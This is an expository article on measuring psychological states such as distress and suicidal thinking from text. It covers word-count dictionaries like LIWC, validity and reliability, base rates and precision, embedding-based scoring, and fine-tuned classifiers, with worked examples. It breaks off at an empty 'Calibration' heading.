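# Word-count dictionaries and learned classifiers as measures of psychological states in text

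## Psychological states, texts and the standards a measure is checked against

Text-based psychological measurement estimates a person's mental condition from what that person writes. Low, Mair and colleagues, in *Text Psychometrics*, trace it to the General Inquirer, a program that counted words on the first commercial computers in the 1960s. Tools such as Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) still count words, reporting how much of a text comes from fixed word lists, or dictionaries. The main alternative is a learned classifier, a model that scores text using patterns learned from data. Both methods turn a text into a number or a label. Whether that result is believable depends on the standard it is checked against, and choosing a standard is less straightforward than it seems.

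A chat message raises separate questions about what the writer feels, what the writer means to express, what a reader perceives, and what a clinician would conclude. The answers can differ and still all be correct. Suppose a student who has slept badly for a month and feels close to despair writes to a friend, "lol i'm fine, just so done with everything this week." The student doesn't want to worry the friend, so the message expresses mild exasperation. The friend, who knows the student has exams, perceives tiredness. A stranger who reviews chats for a safety team might perceive suicidal thinking in "done with everything". A clinician would conclude very little before asking about sleep, appetite and how long this has gone on, since a diagnosis of major depression requires symptoms that last at least two weeks.

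Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, measured some of these gaps. In their study, 1,101 participants submitted 7,200 of their own social media posts, each with text and an image, and labelled both the emotion that the triggering event caused and the emotion that the post expressed. The main emotion differed between the two labels in about 10% of posts, from 2% where the post expressed joy to 15% where it expressed disgust. Participants tended to leave out negative feelings and rarely added new ones. Three readers then tried to reconstruct the participant's answers for each of 1,440 posts. On F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.47 between readers and participants and 0.57 among readers. Readers' descriptions of the triggering event were also closer to one another's than to the participant's, so readers shared some of their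 errors. All the participants were native English speakers in the UK and Ireland, and private chats without pictures might give different figures.

### Constructs and criteria

A construct is something researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly, such as distress. Simons, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *From traces to measures*, contrast constructs with surface features of a text. Anyone can count the pronouns in a message, but the author's attitude has to be inferred from its effects on language. Constructs include psychological states, which are temporary conditions such as sadness tonight or suicidal thinking this week, and traits, which are lasting dispositions such as a general tendency to worry. A trait score should stay roughly the same from one month to the next, but a state score that never changed would be suspect.

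Since nobody can look at the construct itself, researchers compare a score with some outside standard, the criterion. Four are in common use.

The cheapest standard is a reader's label, and most emotion datasets use it. It records the emotion readers perceive, including the shared misreadings just described, and it depends partly on who the reader is. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* that readers of the writer's own age group, gender and racial group matched the writer's labels somewhat better than other readers did (F1 of 0.32 against 0.28).

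Self-report comes closer to the feeling, but much depends on how and when the question is asked. Li and colleagues asked writers which emotions a post expressed, rather than what they felt. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compares two speech datasets in which speakers rated themselves at different times. It measures their agreement with observers' averaged ratings using a coefficient on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In one dataset, speakers rated themselves straight after a monologue, and agreement was 0.35 on how pleasant the emotion was and absent on how calm or excited the speaker felt. In the other, speakers rated themselves after re-watching their recordings, and agreement was higher, at 0.78 on pleasantness and 0.56 on calm or excitement. The second dataset used acted speech, which may explain some of the difference, but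 it also seems plausible that people who watch themselves on video become partly observers.

People also withhold what they think or feel, and their psychological states change over time. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019) pooled 71 studies in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* and found that about 60% of people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts at an earlier assessment. Concealment explains only part of this, because follow-up in the cohort studies averaged 9.1 years and many of these people may have had no such thoughts when asked.

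Clinicians make a diagnosis by applying professional judgement and a published set of rules, but repeated diagnoses of the same patient do not always match. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* gives a kappa of 0.28 for repeated diagnoses of major depressive disorder in the field trials of DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. Florian Seemüller, in the collection *DSM-5*, lists higher values for other conditions, including 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.56 for bipolar I disorder. Structured interviews, in which the interviewer follows a script, can improve agreement a lot. *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression* reports a kappa of 0.84 between two raters for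 major depression, but the second rater watched a video of the first rater's interview, so the patient could not give different answers the second time. A diagnosis also covers weeks or months and cannot confirm what someone felt while typing one message.

Later behaviour, such as a suicide attempt that leads to hospital treatment, is the hardest of the four standards to dispute. It is also rare, comes late, and depends on much besides the earlier state, including access to means, treatment, and whether a friend happened to call. If a warning leads to help that prevents the behaviour, the warning counts as a false alarm.

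### Evidence for validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Shepard (2016) takes this consensus definition from the joint testing standards of three American professional associations. Under this definition, validity applies to a specific interpretation and use of scores from LIWC or a classifier, not to the tool itself. A dictionary's sadness score might support a claim about the average mood of a million posts but give no support to a decision to interrupt one person's chat.

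The evidence comes in several kinds. Content evidence concerns coverage: does the measure respond to the full range of ways in which people express the construct? Low and colleagues point out that a classifier for eating and body-image concerns can perform well on a test set and still miss the word "anorexia", because few texts in the set contained it. Convergent evidence shows that a score goes together with other measures of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that it does not go together too closely with measures of something else. A distress score that followed anger, or the length of the message, as closely as it followed distress would fail on the discriminant side however well it did on the convergent one. Predictive evidence links a score to something that happens later. Low and colleagues, for instance, tried to predict from the opening part of a crisis-counselling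 conversation whether the counsellor would mark the person as at imminent risk. (The criterion there is the counsellor's judgement, not what the person went on to do.)

Some theorists give little weight to convergent and discriminant correlations, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. They prefer experiments in which changing the construct changes the score. Low and colleagues outline one for anxiety, in which people are randomly assigned to a relaxing or an anxiety-inducing task and then write about how they feel. Scores should be lower after the relaxing task. This method suits states better than traits, since an experimenter can change a mood in ten minutes. No ethics board would allow such an experiment for suicidal thinking, so measures of it have to be validated mostly with correlations, even though their mistakes do the most harm.

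### Reliability and the ceiling it sets

Reliability is the consistency of a measure, defined as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people or occasions rather than random error. Researchers estimate it by repeating the measurement, for example with a second rater, on a second occasion or with a second question about the same thing.

A dictionary gives the same score every time it scores the same text, and a prompted language model can come close. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) warns against mistaking this consistency for validity. In public consultations, a language model's labels may reflect institutional positioning and strategy, where a private survey would reflect attitudes. The gap may vary systematically by country or type of stakeholder, in which case more data will not average it out. A tougher test of reliability than rescoring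 the same text would be to score another message the same person wrote within the same hour and check whether the scores agree.

Low reliability weakens every correlation. A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the criterion)

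The true r cannot exceed 1, so the highest correlation a study can observe is the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Suppose a text-based depression score has a reliability of 0.70 and the criterion is a diagnosis with the kappa of 0.28 from the DSM-5 field trials, treating kappa as a rough reliability. The maximum is √(0.70 × 0.28), or about 0.44. With the structured interviews at 0.84, it is √(0.70 × 0.84), or about 0.77. An observed correlation of 0.40 would then be 90% of the maximum in the first study and about half of it in the second. Anyone who compares two published correlations without checking how reliable the criteria are may well pick the worse tool.

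Independence of errors is a big assumption. If random slips explained why readers disagree with authors, pooling several readers should remove much of the disagreement. When Bagdon and colleagues took the majority vote of three readers, F1 against the author went from 0.47 to 0.48. Most of the disagreement seems to come from errors that readers share, or from information that the post does not contain. A classifier trained on readers' labels can learn the shared errors too, and it will then agree with new readers without agreeing any better with the author.

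### Counts, precision and base rates

Many decisions require a yes or no, and the basic data for these is a table of four counts. McHugh and colleagues give totals across all their studies, with expressed suicidal thoughts as the "test" and later suicide as the criterion.

| | Later died by suicide | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had expressed suicidal thoughts | 2,082 | 125,034 | 127,116 |
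| Had not | 3,729 | 4,538,458 | 4,542,187 |
| Total | 5,811 | 4,663,492 | 4,669,303 |

The base rate is how common the outcome is among the people examined, here 5,811 out of 4,669,303, or 0.12%. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of real cases that the test flags: 2,082 out of 5,811, or 36%. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged cases that are real: 2,082 out of 127,116, or 1.6%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and comes to 0.03. Plain accuracy is useless here. The test classifies 97% of people correctly, and a rule that flagged nobody would reach 99.9%. (Two very large studies dominate these totals. McHugh and colleagues' own pooled estimates, which weight the studies differently, are 41% for recall and, in cohort studies only, 1.7% for precision.)

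These figures depend on the cutoff score that separates yes from no. The area under the curve (AUC) is calculated without choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the AUC does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing tools but a poor guide to the results of using one in practice.

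Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, show that an algorithm can distinguish future cases from other people fairly well and still have low precision when the outcome is rare. They reviewed 53 studies, most of which used health records and registries, and found AUCs from 0.69 to 0.93. They then applied a hypothetical algorithm, ten times as likely to flag future cases as other people, to populations with different base rates. Its precision is 0.1% for suicide in the general population (base rate 0.01% a year), 17% for suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm (2%), and 66% for repeated self-harm after such treatment (16%). Base rates affect precision in the same way when the data are chat messages.

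A study's design can also produce a high base rate. One study in the review compared controls with children who had harmed themselves, and 47% of its 600 subjects were cases. It reported a precision of 90% with an algorithm that discriminated about as well as the hypothetical one. The algorithm is unlikely to be as precise in a service where one user in a thousand is at risk.

### Decisions about users and about model outputs

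Safety teams at AI companies face these measurement problems when they decide whether to show a user a helpline number, pass the conversation to a more cautious model or bring in a person. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is a base rate for what people write, and the rate for what they feel could be higher or lower. OpenAI has also described signs of risk as subtle and spread across messages, so a single line like the student's may be the wrong thing to score.

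Other decisions concern text that a model produces, such as whether a reply is cold, manipulative or unfit for someone in distress. Diagnosis doesn't apply to a model, and there is no accepted way to check a model's report of its own feelings. Readers' labels are weak evidence of a human writer's inner state, but they are a sensible criterion here because the construct is how the reply comes across. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters gave human-written replies an average of 3.71 for empathy and replies from three language models averages between 4.14 and 4.20. Those ratings support a claim about perceived empathy, but a claim that the replies helped anyone would require evidence of how the recipients felt afterwards.

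Expert readers disagree as well. OpenAI had clinicians judge whether model replies in mental health conversations were desirable, and the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If about half the replies were desirable, chance would produce 50% agreement, and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54.

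## How dictionary word counts work and where they go wrong

A dictionary program counts words that someone has chosen in advance as signs of a psychological state, such as sadness. It can score a message without labels from readers, writers or clinicians. Much of the method's appeal is that anyone can read the list and repeat the count. Most of its errors also come from the list, because it contains words without the context in which they will appear.

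### From the General Inquirer to LIWC-22

Before computers, psychologists wrote coding manuals and trained raters to mark passages for themes. The General Inquirer, built at Harvard, automated part of this work. *Closed- and Open-Vocabulary Approaches to Text Analysis*, by Eichstaedt, Kern and colleagues, reports that the program's makers produced more than 25 dictionaries between 1962 and 1965, and that the latest version has 182 dictionaries covering 8,281 words. A 1975 guide cautioned users against "unrealistic expectations" about how easy the program would be to use.

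Martha Francis and James Pennebaker developed LIWC in the early 1990s to analyse essays from expressive writing studies and find out why the writing helped people. Other researchers soon applied the program to speeches, blogs and social media. By April 2020, its three main versions had 8,800 citations, compared with 2,700 for the General Inquirer. LIWC-22 has over 100 built-in dictionaries, according to LIWC's *How It Works*. Word counting works far better on an essay of several hundred words about the writer's own life than on a chat message, and the move to short posts made some old weaknesses much more serious.

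### Building and testing a category

Developers pick words that they believe represent a construct, much as a psychologist picks items for a questionnaire. The words don't have to be synonyms. One dictionary for agency, the sense of acting on one's own decisions, includes "authoritative", "masterful", "choice" and "decide". For one set of General Inquirer dictionaries, several judges rated each word on up to three scales: positive or negative, strong or weak, and active or passive. They rated "calm" as positive, weak and passive. The judges made more than 10,000 ratings, and the resulting lists covered 98% of the words in texts of the time.

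LIWC-22 uses machine learning to help users build custom word lists. According to LIWC's *Dictionary Workbench*, the user types in a few words, and the program suggests others with similar meanings, using models pretrained on large text collections. The user still chooses which suggestions to keep.

Categories can overlap. In LIWC-22 every anger word is also a negative emotion word, and "celebrate" counts towards both positive emotion and achievement. If a text scores high on several categories, the same few words may account for all the high scores.

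Testing a word list is harder than testing a questionnaire. With a questionnaire, developers can check whether people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest. But someone who has just written "sad" has little reason to add "unhappy", so two good sadness words may rarely occur together. Eichstaedt and colleagues recommend checking whether the usual meanings of the most frequent words in a category fit its label, and having people read a sample of matches from the texts under study.

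They tried a version of the first check on dictionaries from LIWC2007, LIWC2015 and DICTION, a program for political speeches. For each category, they took the most frequent word and looked up its most common sense in WordNet, a database of word meanings. That sense did not fit the category in seven LIWC2007 dictionaries, including sadness and health, and in six DICTION dictionaries. LIWC2015 had no such mismatches, but a category can pass this check and still contain many ambiguous words among its less frequent ones.

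### The count

The program first splits the text into words. It compares each word with the entries in a category, counts the matches and divides by the length of the text:

category score = 100 × matches / total words

Some entries are stems with an asterisk, which match any word that begins with those letters, so "happ*" matches "happy", "happier" and "happiness". In LIWC's example, a 1,000-word speech with 50 positive emotion words scores 5.0% for positive emotion.

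The sentence "I am not sad anymore, I just miss my old job" has 11 words. One of them, "sad", is on an invented negative emotion list, {sad, hopeless, cry, alone}, so the negative emotion score is 100 × 1/11, or 9.1%. Three are first-person singular pronouns ("I", "I" and "my"), so the score for that category is 100 × 3/11, or 27.3%.

Both counts are correct, but the first is a poor measure of sadness. The program counted a feeling that the writer denied and did not count "miss", which expresses the regret. Adding "miss" to the list would raise the score to 18.2%, but the entry would also match "don't miss the bus". LIWC's 2007 list includes "miss", and Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013) found in *Choosing the Right Words* that it was the second most frequent negative emotion entry in 12.7 million Facebook posts.

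How the text is prepared also affects the score. Many text-analysis projects delete stop words, which are very common words such as "a" and "the". *Using natural language processing to analyse text data in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Maarouf and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standard way to simplify data. If a program deleted "I", "am", "not", "just" and "my" from the example, five words would remain, the negative emotion score would rise from 9.1% to 20%, and the pronoun score would fall to zero. Two category scores are therefore comparable only if the text was prepared the same way for both.

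The student's message, "lol i'm fine, just so done with everything this week", contains no words from the invented list, so it scores zero for negative emotion. But "lol" is on LIWC's 2007 positive emotion list. One match in ten words gives a score of 10%, so by this measure the message is at least twice as positive as the speech in LIWC's example.

### Weights and negation rules

A plain list treats "sad" and "hopeless" as equally strong evidence. A weighted list gives each word a number, and the program adds up the numbers where it would otherwise add up matches:

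weighted score = 100 × sum of (weight × count) / total words

A plain count gives "I feel sad tonight" and "I feel hopeless tonight" the same score, 25%, because one of the four words in each matches the dictionary. With invented weights of 0.6 for "sad" and 1.0 for "hopeless", the first sentence scores 15% and the second 25%.

The weights can come from human raters or from data. Eichstaedt and colleagues used similar arithmetic with 2,000 topics, groups of words that an algorithm found occurring together in 14 million Facebook posts. To score a person on a topic, they multiplied how often the person used each word by the strength of the word's link to the topic, then added up the products. A topic is in effect a small dictionary whose words and weights both come from data, so the boundary between dictionaries and learned models is not sharp.

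Some programs also combine categories into a single score. DICTION calculates "certainty" by adding four standardised scores, including tenacity and insistence, and subtracting four others, including ambivalence and self-reference. Eichstaedt and colleagues advise against such composites because one misleading component can make the total hard to interpret.

Handling negation requires a rule about word order. A simple one ignores a match if "not", "no" or "never" appears among the three words before it. The example sentence then scores zero, which is arguably better than 9.1%, but the score loses the hint that the writer used to be sad. The rule would also ignore "sad" in "I'm not just sad, I'm hopeless", where the writer is plainly sad, and count it in "nobody who knows me would call me sad". Adding more rules corrects the scores of some sentences but makes others wrong, and each one makes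 the score harder to check by hand.

The original General Inquirer already had such rules, in routines that told word senses apart and took word order into account. Researchers who now load its dictionaries into general word-counting software usually get the word lists without these routines.

### Why pronouns give steadier counts than emotion words

Function words are the grammatical words of a language, such as pronouns, articles, prepositions and conjunctions. Content words, including emotion words, carry the subject matter. English has fewer than 200 common function words, but they make up over half of the words people use.

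This imbalance is an example of Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. In English, the word with rank r makes up about 0.1/r of a text, at least for the first thousand ranks, so the most common word, "the", makes up about 10% of a text and the word ranked 1,000th appears about once in 10,000 words. In posts by 65,896 Facebook users, Eichstaedt and colleagues found that 96 words accounted for more than half of all word use. "The" occurred about as often as all emotion words combined.

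They also report that 500 randomly selected words contained 56 pronouns but only 11 negative emotion words. Larger counts vary less relative to their size. If words occur independently, the typical random variation in a count is a little under its square root, which is about 7 for the pronouns (13% of the count) and a little over 3 for the negative emotion words (30%). Two 500-word samples from a writer whose mood had not changed could easily contain 8 and 14 negative emotion words.

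Eichstaedt and colleagues argue that people use function words without conscious attention and can't easily monitor or alter them. If so, pronouns might reveal something about a writer who, like the student, chooses emotion words carefully.

The psychological meaning of "me" words is less clear. LIWC's developers link a low rate of them to confidence and high social standing, and researchers have also studied first-person pronouns as a sign of depression. But a high rate may simply mean that someone is describing their day. The 27.3% in the example sentence is exact but has several possible explanations, and a longer text would make the figure steadier without showing which explanation is right.

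### Short messages

The average Facebook post in Eichstaedt and colleagues' data had about 21 words. At a rate of 11 per 500, a post of that length should contain 21 × 11/500, or about 0.46, negative emotion words. Each word has a probability of 0.978 of not being one. If matches are independent, the probability that all 21 words miss the list is 0.978 to the power of 21, or about 63%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

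| Words in message | Expected negative emotion words | Chance of none | Expected pronouns | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 80% | 1.1 | 30% |
| 21 | 0.46 | 63% | 2.4 | 8% |
| 50 | 1.1 | 33% | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 2.2 | 11% | 11.2 | under 0.1% |

The real share of zeros is probably higher. Emotion words tend to cluster, since someone upset may use three in one post while someone discussing football may use none. For the same average, clustering leaves more posts without any. The figure of 21 also includes punctuation marks and emoticons, so the typical post has fewer than 21 words. A narrower category such as sadness would produce even more zeros.

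A 21-word message with one negative-emotion match scores 4.8%, more than double the average rate of 2.2%. With no matches, it scores 0%. No score in between is possible at that length, so a single word can change the result from no negative emotion to far above normal.

LIWC's developers recommend some scepticism about texts with fewer than 25 to 50 words. Even at 50 words, a third of messages written at the average rate would score zero. A message needs about 135 words to have a 95% chance of at least one match. Researchers can pool a person's messages to get enough words, and about 24 average Facebook posts would supply 500. But those posts might span several weeks, and the pooled score would then reflect the person's general disposition more than a passing state.

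### False matches

A dictionary can also count a word that doesn't express the listed emotion in context. Schwartz and colleagues had three judges read 1,000 Facebook posts, half containing a word from LIWC's 2007 positive emotion list and half containing one from its negative emotion list. The judges decided whether the word contributed to that emotion in its sentence. By majority vote, 67.9% of the positive matches and 72.8% of the negative ones were correct, or 70.4% overall. The standard was lenient, since "happy" in "Happy New Year" counted as correct. All three judges agreed on only 74% of the posts, compared with 34% expected by chance.

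One annotator then sorted 100 of the incorrect matches by cause.

| Cause | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word sense | 38 | "play" for playing a video file |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "play" for a theatre performance |
| Negation | 16 | "don't be afraid to fail" |
| Wishing for the state | 6 | wishing that everyone could be happy |
| Stem matches an unrelated word | 5 | "numb*" matches "number" |
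| Other | 24 | memes, sarcasm, posts in other languages |

The counts add up to 104, perhaps because a few matches received two labels. About half of the errors come from ambiguity in word sense or part of speech, and 21% come from negation if wishes are counted as negation.

These are shares of the errors, which made up about 30% of all matches. Negation and wishing therefore caused errors in only about 6% of matches. A rule that removed all of those errors and no correct matches would raise precision from 70% to about 75%. Ambiguity caused more errors in these posts than negation did, although the example sentence makes negation look like the main weakness of word counting.

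Irony is harder to assess. Feuerriegel and colleagues name it as a typical cause of errors in keyword counts. In the Facebook sample, clear sarcasm was one of several problems grouped as "other", so it caused less than a quarter of the errors the annotator found. Judges who saw only one post may have missed some irony and so marked those matches as correct.

Error rates also depend on the kind of text and how strict the judges are. Schwartz and colleagues cite an earlier test on an online breast cancer support group, in which LIWC found 88% of the emotion words, but only 31% of its matches expressed the emotion in question.

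Ambiguity matters most when it affects a common word. Zipf's law applies within categories, so a few entries can supply most of the matches in a list of several hundred. In LIWC2007, two or three words produced half of the matches for the friends category, and "honey" was among the most frequent. In the Facebook posts, "love" and "like" were the most frequent positive emotion entries. Together they occurred about 1.6 million times, more than "good", "friend*" and "happy" combined. "Like" is often a preposition, as in "looks like rain". In comparisons between regions, a few such words can reverse the sign of a category's correlation with well-being.

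A word's meaning can also depend on the setting or the decade. DICTION's developers put "left" in a category called liberation because they had politics in mind, but in most texts the word means that somebody went away. LIWC2007 counts "sick" as negative emotion, but many young people use it as praise.

Schwartz and colleagues tried removing ambiguous words from the lists. They estimated how often each word appears as its most common part of speech, and how often it has its most common meaning when used that way. They multiplied the two proportions and squared the result, because the word on the list and the word in the text must both have the usual meaning. A word that is a verb 80% of the time and has its most common meaning in 75% of those uses scores (0.80 × 0.75)², or 0.36. Removing words that scored below 0.50 raised precision from 70.4% to 77.3% but left only 471 of the 1,000 matches.

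Someone with millions of posts can tolerate losing half of the matches, but the loss is serious for a single message. The shorter negative emotion list kept 232 of its 500 matches. At that rate, the share of 21-word messages that score zero would rise from 63% to about 81%.

### When errors average out

LIWC's developers acknowledge that it can miscount ambiguous words. Their example is "mad", which LIWC counts as anger although "he's mad for her" expresses joy. They argue that this seldom matters, because a happy writer will normally use several positive words and few other angry ones, so the overall counts will still reflect the writer's mood.

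The argument is reasonable for an essay, but a 21-word message usually contains no other emotion words to offset a false match. If it contains one negative emotion word, the Facebook results suggest a roughly one in four chance that the match is false.

The argument also assumes that errors are fairly random, but some come from the topic or the community. People on a gaming forum often write "I just died" when their characters are killed, which raises the forum's score for death words. Adding more posts from the forum would make that score more precise without making it more accurate.

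That example comes from *Looking for Razors and Needles in a Haystack* (Ptaszynski, Zasko-Zielinska and colleagues, 2021), which applied LIWC to Reddit posts that trained annotators and suicide experts had labelled. Some posts were suicidal and others only looked suicidal at first glance. In a post that began "Corona take me away", LIWC counted "corona" as a reward word, apparently in the sense of a crown. In a question about suicide, it counted "successfully" as both reward and positive emotion. When a person wrote that they had nobody to talk to and planned to drink, it counted "talk" as leisure and "drink" as ingestion, the category for food and eating.

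The positive emotion words that a dictionary counts in a suicidal post sometimes do express positive emotion. Farewell letters often thank family and friends, and a person who has decided to die may write with relief about reaching a goal. It would still be a mistake to conclude from these words that the writer is safe, and better counting would not prevent that mistake.

Ptaszynski and colleagues tried to reduce such mistakes by looking at pairs of categories. In forums they rated high-risk, death words and words about the future were correlated in suicidal posts (0.43) but not in the lookalikes (0.04). Death words and apostrophes showed the opposite pattern (−0.01 in suicidal posts and 0.35 in lookalikes), mostly because of contractions such as "I'm dead". Neither contrast held up with rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few extreme posts, so these pairs need further study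 before a safety team could use them as rules.

They conclude that the lack of context makes LIWC unsuitable for psychological and linguistic studies in general, and they plan to replace its categories with trained classifiers. Their examples support a narrower claim, that single category scores can mislead anyone trying to tell suicidal posts from similar ones. The examples don't establish how often this happens, or whether the same categories would fail on long personal essays.

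## How embeddings, fine-tuned classifiers and prompted language models score a text

Trained classifiers like those Ptaszynski and colleagues have in mind are one of several learned methods, which vary widely in how much training they involve. The simplest method needs only a few words or sentences that describe the construct, while the most demanding adjusts millions of numbers until its output matches thousands of labels. Prompted language models are hard to place on this scale because they have already had a lot of general training but may get no labels for the task.

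### Similarity to anchor words and sentences

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or a text. Programs compute word embeddings by analyzing which words occur near one another in a large text collection, so words with similar uses get similar vectors. Low and colleagues give the example of "worthless" and "unworthy", whose vectors are close together. A dictionary that contained only "worthless" would miss "unworthy".

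The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. To score a construct, a researcher chooses anchor words for two opposite poles, averages the vectors at each pole to get P and N, and compares the text's vector t with both:

score = cos(t, P) − cos(t, N)

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the despair pole is P = (0.6, 0.8), the contentment pole is N = (1, 0) and a message is t = (0.8, 0.6). All three have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products. It is 0.96 with despair and 0.80 with contentment, and the score is the difference, 0.16. Both similarities are high because people use both sets of words when they talk about feelings, and only the difference shows which pole the message is closer to.

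*Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (Deng and Li, 2026) uses a closely related method called projection. It subtracts N from P, scales the result to length 1 to get an axis, and takes the dot product of that axis and the average vector of the text's words. (If t, P and N all have length 1, projection ranks texts in the same order as the formula above.) The data came from Keep, a Chinese fitness app. In a test on 536 posts about bodily or emotional condition, only 52 contained an anchor word, so a dictionary made of the same anchors could score fewer than 10% of them. Projection scored them all, which greatly reduces the problem of zeros in short messages. It also agreed much better with human raters, although these were the same three scholars who had vetted the anchor words.

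A score means something only in comparison with other texts. A positive score is supposed to indicate that a text leans towards the positive pole, but for mastery experience, or talk of succeeding at things, the average score was 1.95, and the lowest was 1.07 after Deng and Li capped extreme values. By sign alone, practically everyone on Keep leaned towards success every week. Unknown words make comparisons between texts less reliable, because the program gives them a vector of zeros, which pulls the score towards 0. A post full of new slang could score lower on mastery than a post about giving up.

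Mastery experience is one of four axes that represent sources of self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can succeed. Scores on the four axes correlated with one another at 0.79 to 0.96. All four have pleasant words at one end and unpleasant words at the other, so they may largely measure positive tone. Averaging the word vectors also discards word order. Deng and Li deleted one-character words before scoring, which would have removed the most common Chinese words for "not".

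Whole sentences can also serve as anchors, and psychologists already have thousands of them in questionnaires. *Surveying the Dead Minds* (2024) scores paragraphs of Classical Chinese by their average cosine similarity to a questionnaire's items. *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers* (Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari, 2026) translates items on individualism, collectivism and honour into Ottoman Turkish. Because court records rarely name these constructs directly, it expands each item into five sentences that agree with it and five that oppose it.

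The opposing sentences are necessary but may not be enough. *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) compared an example utterance with a statement about a good working relationship with a therapist and with that statement's reversal. The cosine similarity was 0.68 for the statement and 0.71 for the reversal, so the reversal was slightly closer. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another, separated them clearly, scoring the statement 0.09 and the reversal −0.99.

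Questionnaire wording can also create patterns that look psychological. Lin scored interviews with 275 people against a depression questionnaire and a post-traumatic stress questionnaire. Both include a sleep item with nearly the same wording, so talking about sleep raises both scores whether or not the two conditions go together. In the larger of two samples, the correlations among item scores matched the similarity of the items' wording (r = 0.68) more closely than they matched the correlations among people's own answers (r = 0.42). The match with people's answers persisted when Lin paired each interview with someone else's questionnaire. When interviews and questionnaires were correctly paired, individuals' scores tracked distress but were much less informative about specific symptoms.

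Raw values aren't comparable across embedding models either. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026) recommends checking whether a text is closer to the intended target than to a plausible alternative, and whether a different embedding model gives the same order. For distress, anger or tiredness would be a good alternative, since contentment is too easy to distinguish from it.

### A classifier on frozen embeddings

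Cosine similarity has no way of learning which dimensions matter for a construct. With labelled texts, a program can estimate that. The embedding model stays frozen, meaning that training changes nothing inside it, and a small model on top turns the text's vector x into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

Here w holds one weight per dimension, w·x is the sum of each weight times the matching number in x, and b shifts the total up or down. This standard statistical method is called logistic regression. With invented values x = (0.8, 0.3), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, and p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 0.69.

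The program flags a text when its probability exceeds a threshold, so it flags this text at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8. The threshold should depend on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Flagging is worthwhile when the probability p times the harm of a missed case exceeds (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm. If a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2.

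Training sets the weights. A loss function measures the error of each prediction as −ln(p) if the label is positive and −ln(1 − p) if it is negative. For p = 0.69, the loss is 0.37 with a positive label and 1.17 with a negative one. The program then moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss. If the label is positive, a full-size step adds (1 − p) × x to w and (1 − p) to b. In this example, that gives w = (2.25, −0.91) and b = −0.19, which raises the text's score from 0.69 to 0.79. Real training takes much smaller steps and repeats them over all the examples.

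The arithmetic is almost the same as a weighted dictionary's, except that the weights apply to unnamed embedding dimensions rather than to words.

With 200 dimensions, the number in Deng and Li's embeddings, a logistic classifier can perfectly fit practically any labelling of 201 texts, even a random one. Accuracy on so few training texts is therefore no evidence that the classifier will work on new ones. Feuerriegel and colleagues put the usual requirement at more than 1,000 labelled texts, and even then the classifier needs to be tested on texts it wasn't trained on.

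### Fine-tuning and the held-out test

Fine-tuning trains the embedding as well. It starts from a pretrained model such as BERT, which Google trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia and books. The researcher adds an output layer similar to the logistic one above and passes the corrections back through the whole network. BERT has 110 million adjustable numbers, so it can learn combinations of words that a frozen embedding might not distinguish, but it can also learn many patterns unrelated to the psychological state being measured.

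Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, describe a typical training procedure. They took posts labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress, and used 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. They trained four models on the training posts for up to five passes, in very small steps, and kept the version with the best F1 on the validation posts. To save computation, they limited each post to its first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). This cut off part of 59% of the test posts, so a model could miss a statement of despair that came after the cutoff.

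A held-out test is only useful if the held-out texts are new to the classifier. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) examined a collection of 262,276 Reddit records, of which 113,081 were altered copies of other posts. After an ordinary random split, 50.2% of the test records shared an original with a training record. A search for near-duplicate wording flagged only 29.1% of the test set, and 30% of the records that passed the search still shared an original with a training record. They cite an earlier study by Hammad and Rababah, in which F1 dropped from about 0.96 to 0.67 after a similar problem was fixed. Splitting by original post before making any copies prevents this overlap.

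### Calibration

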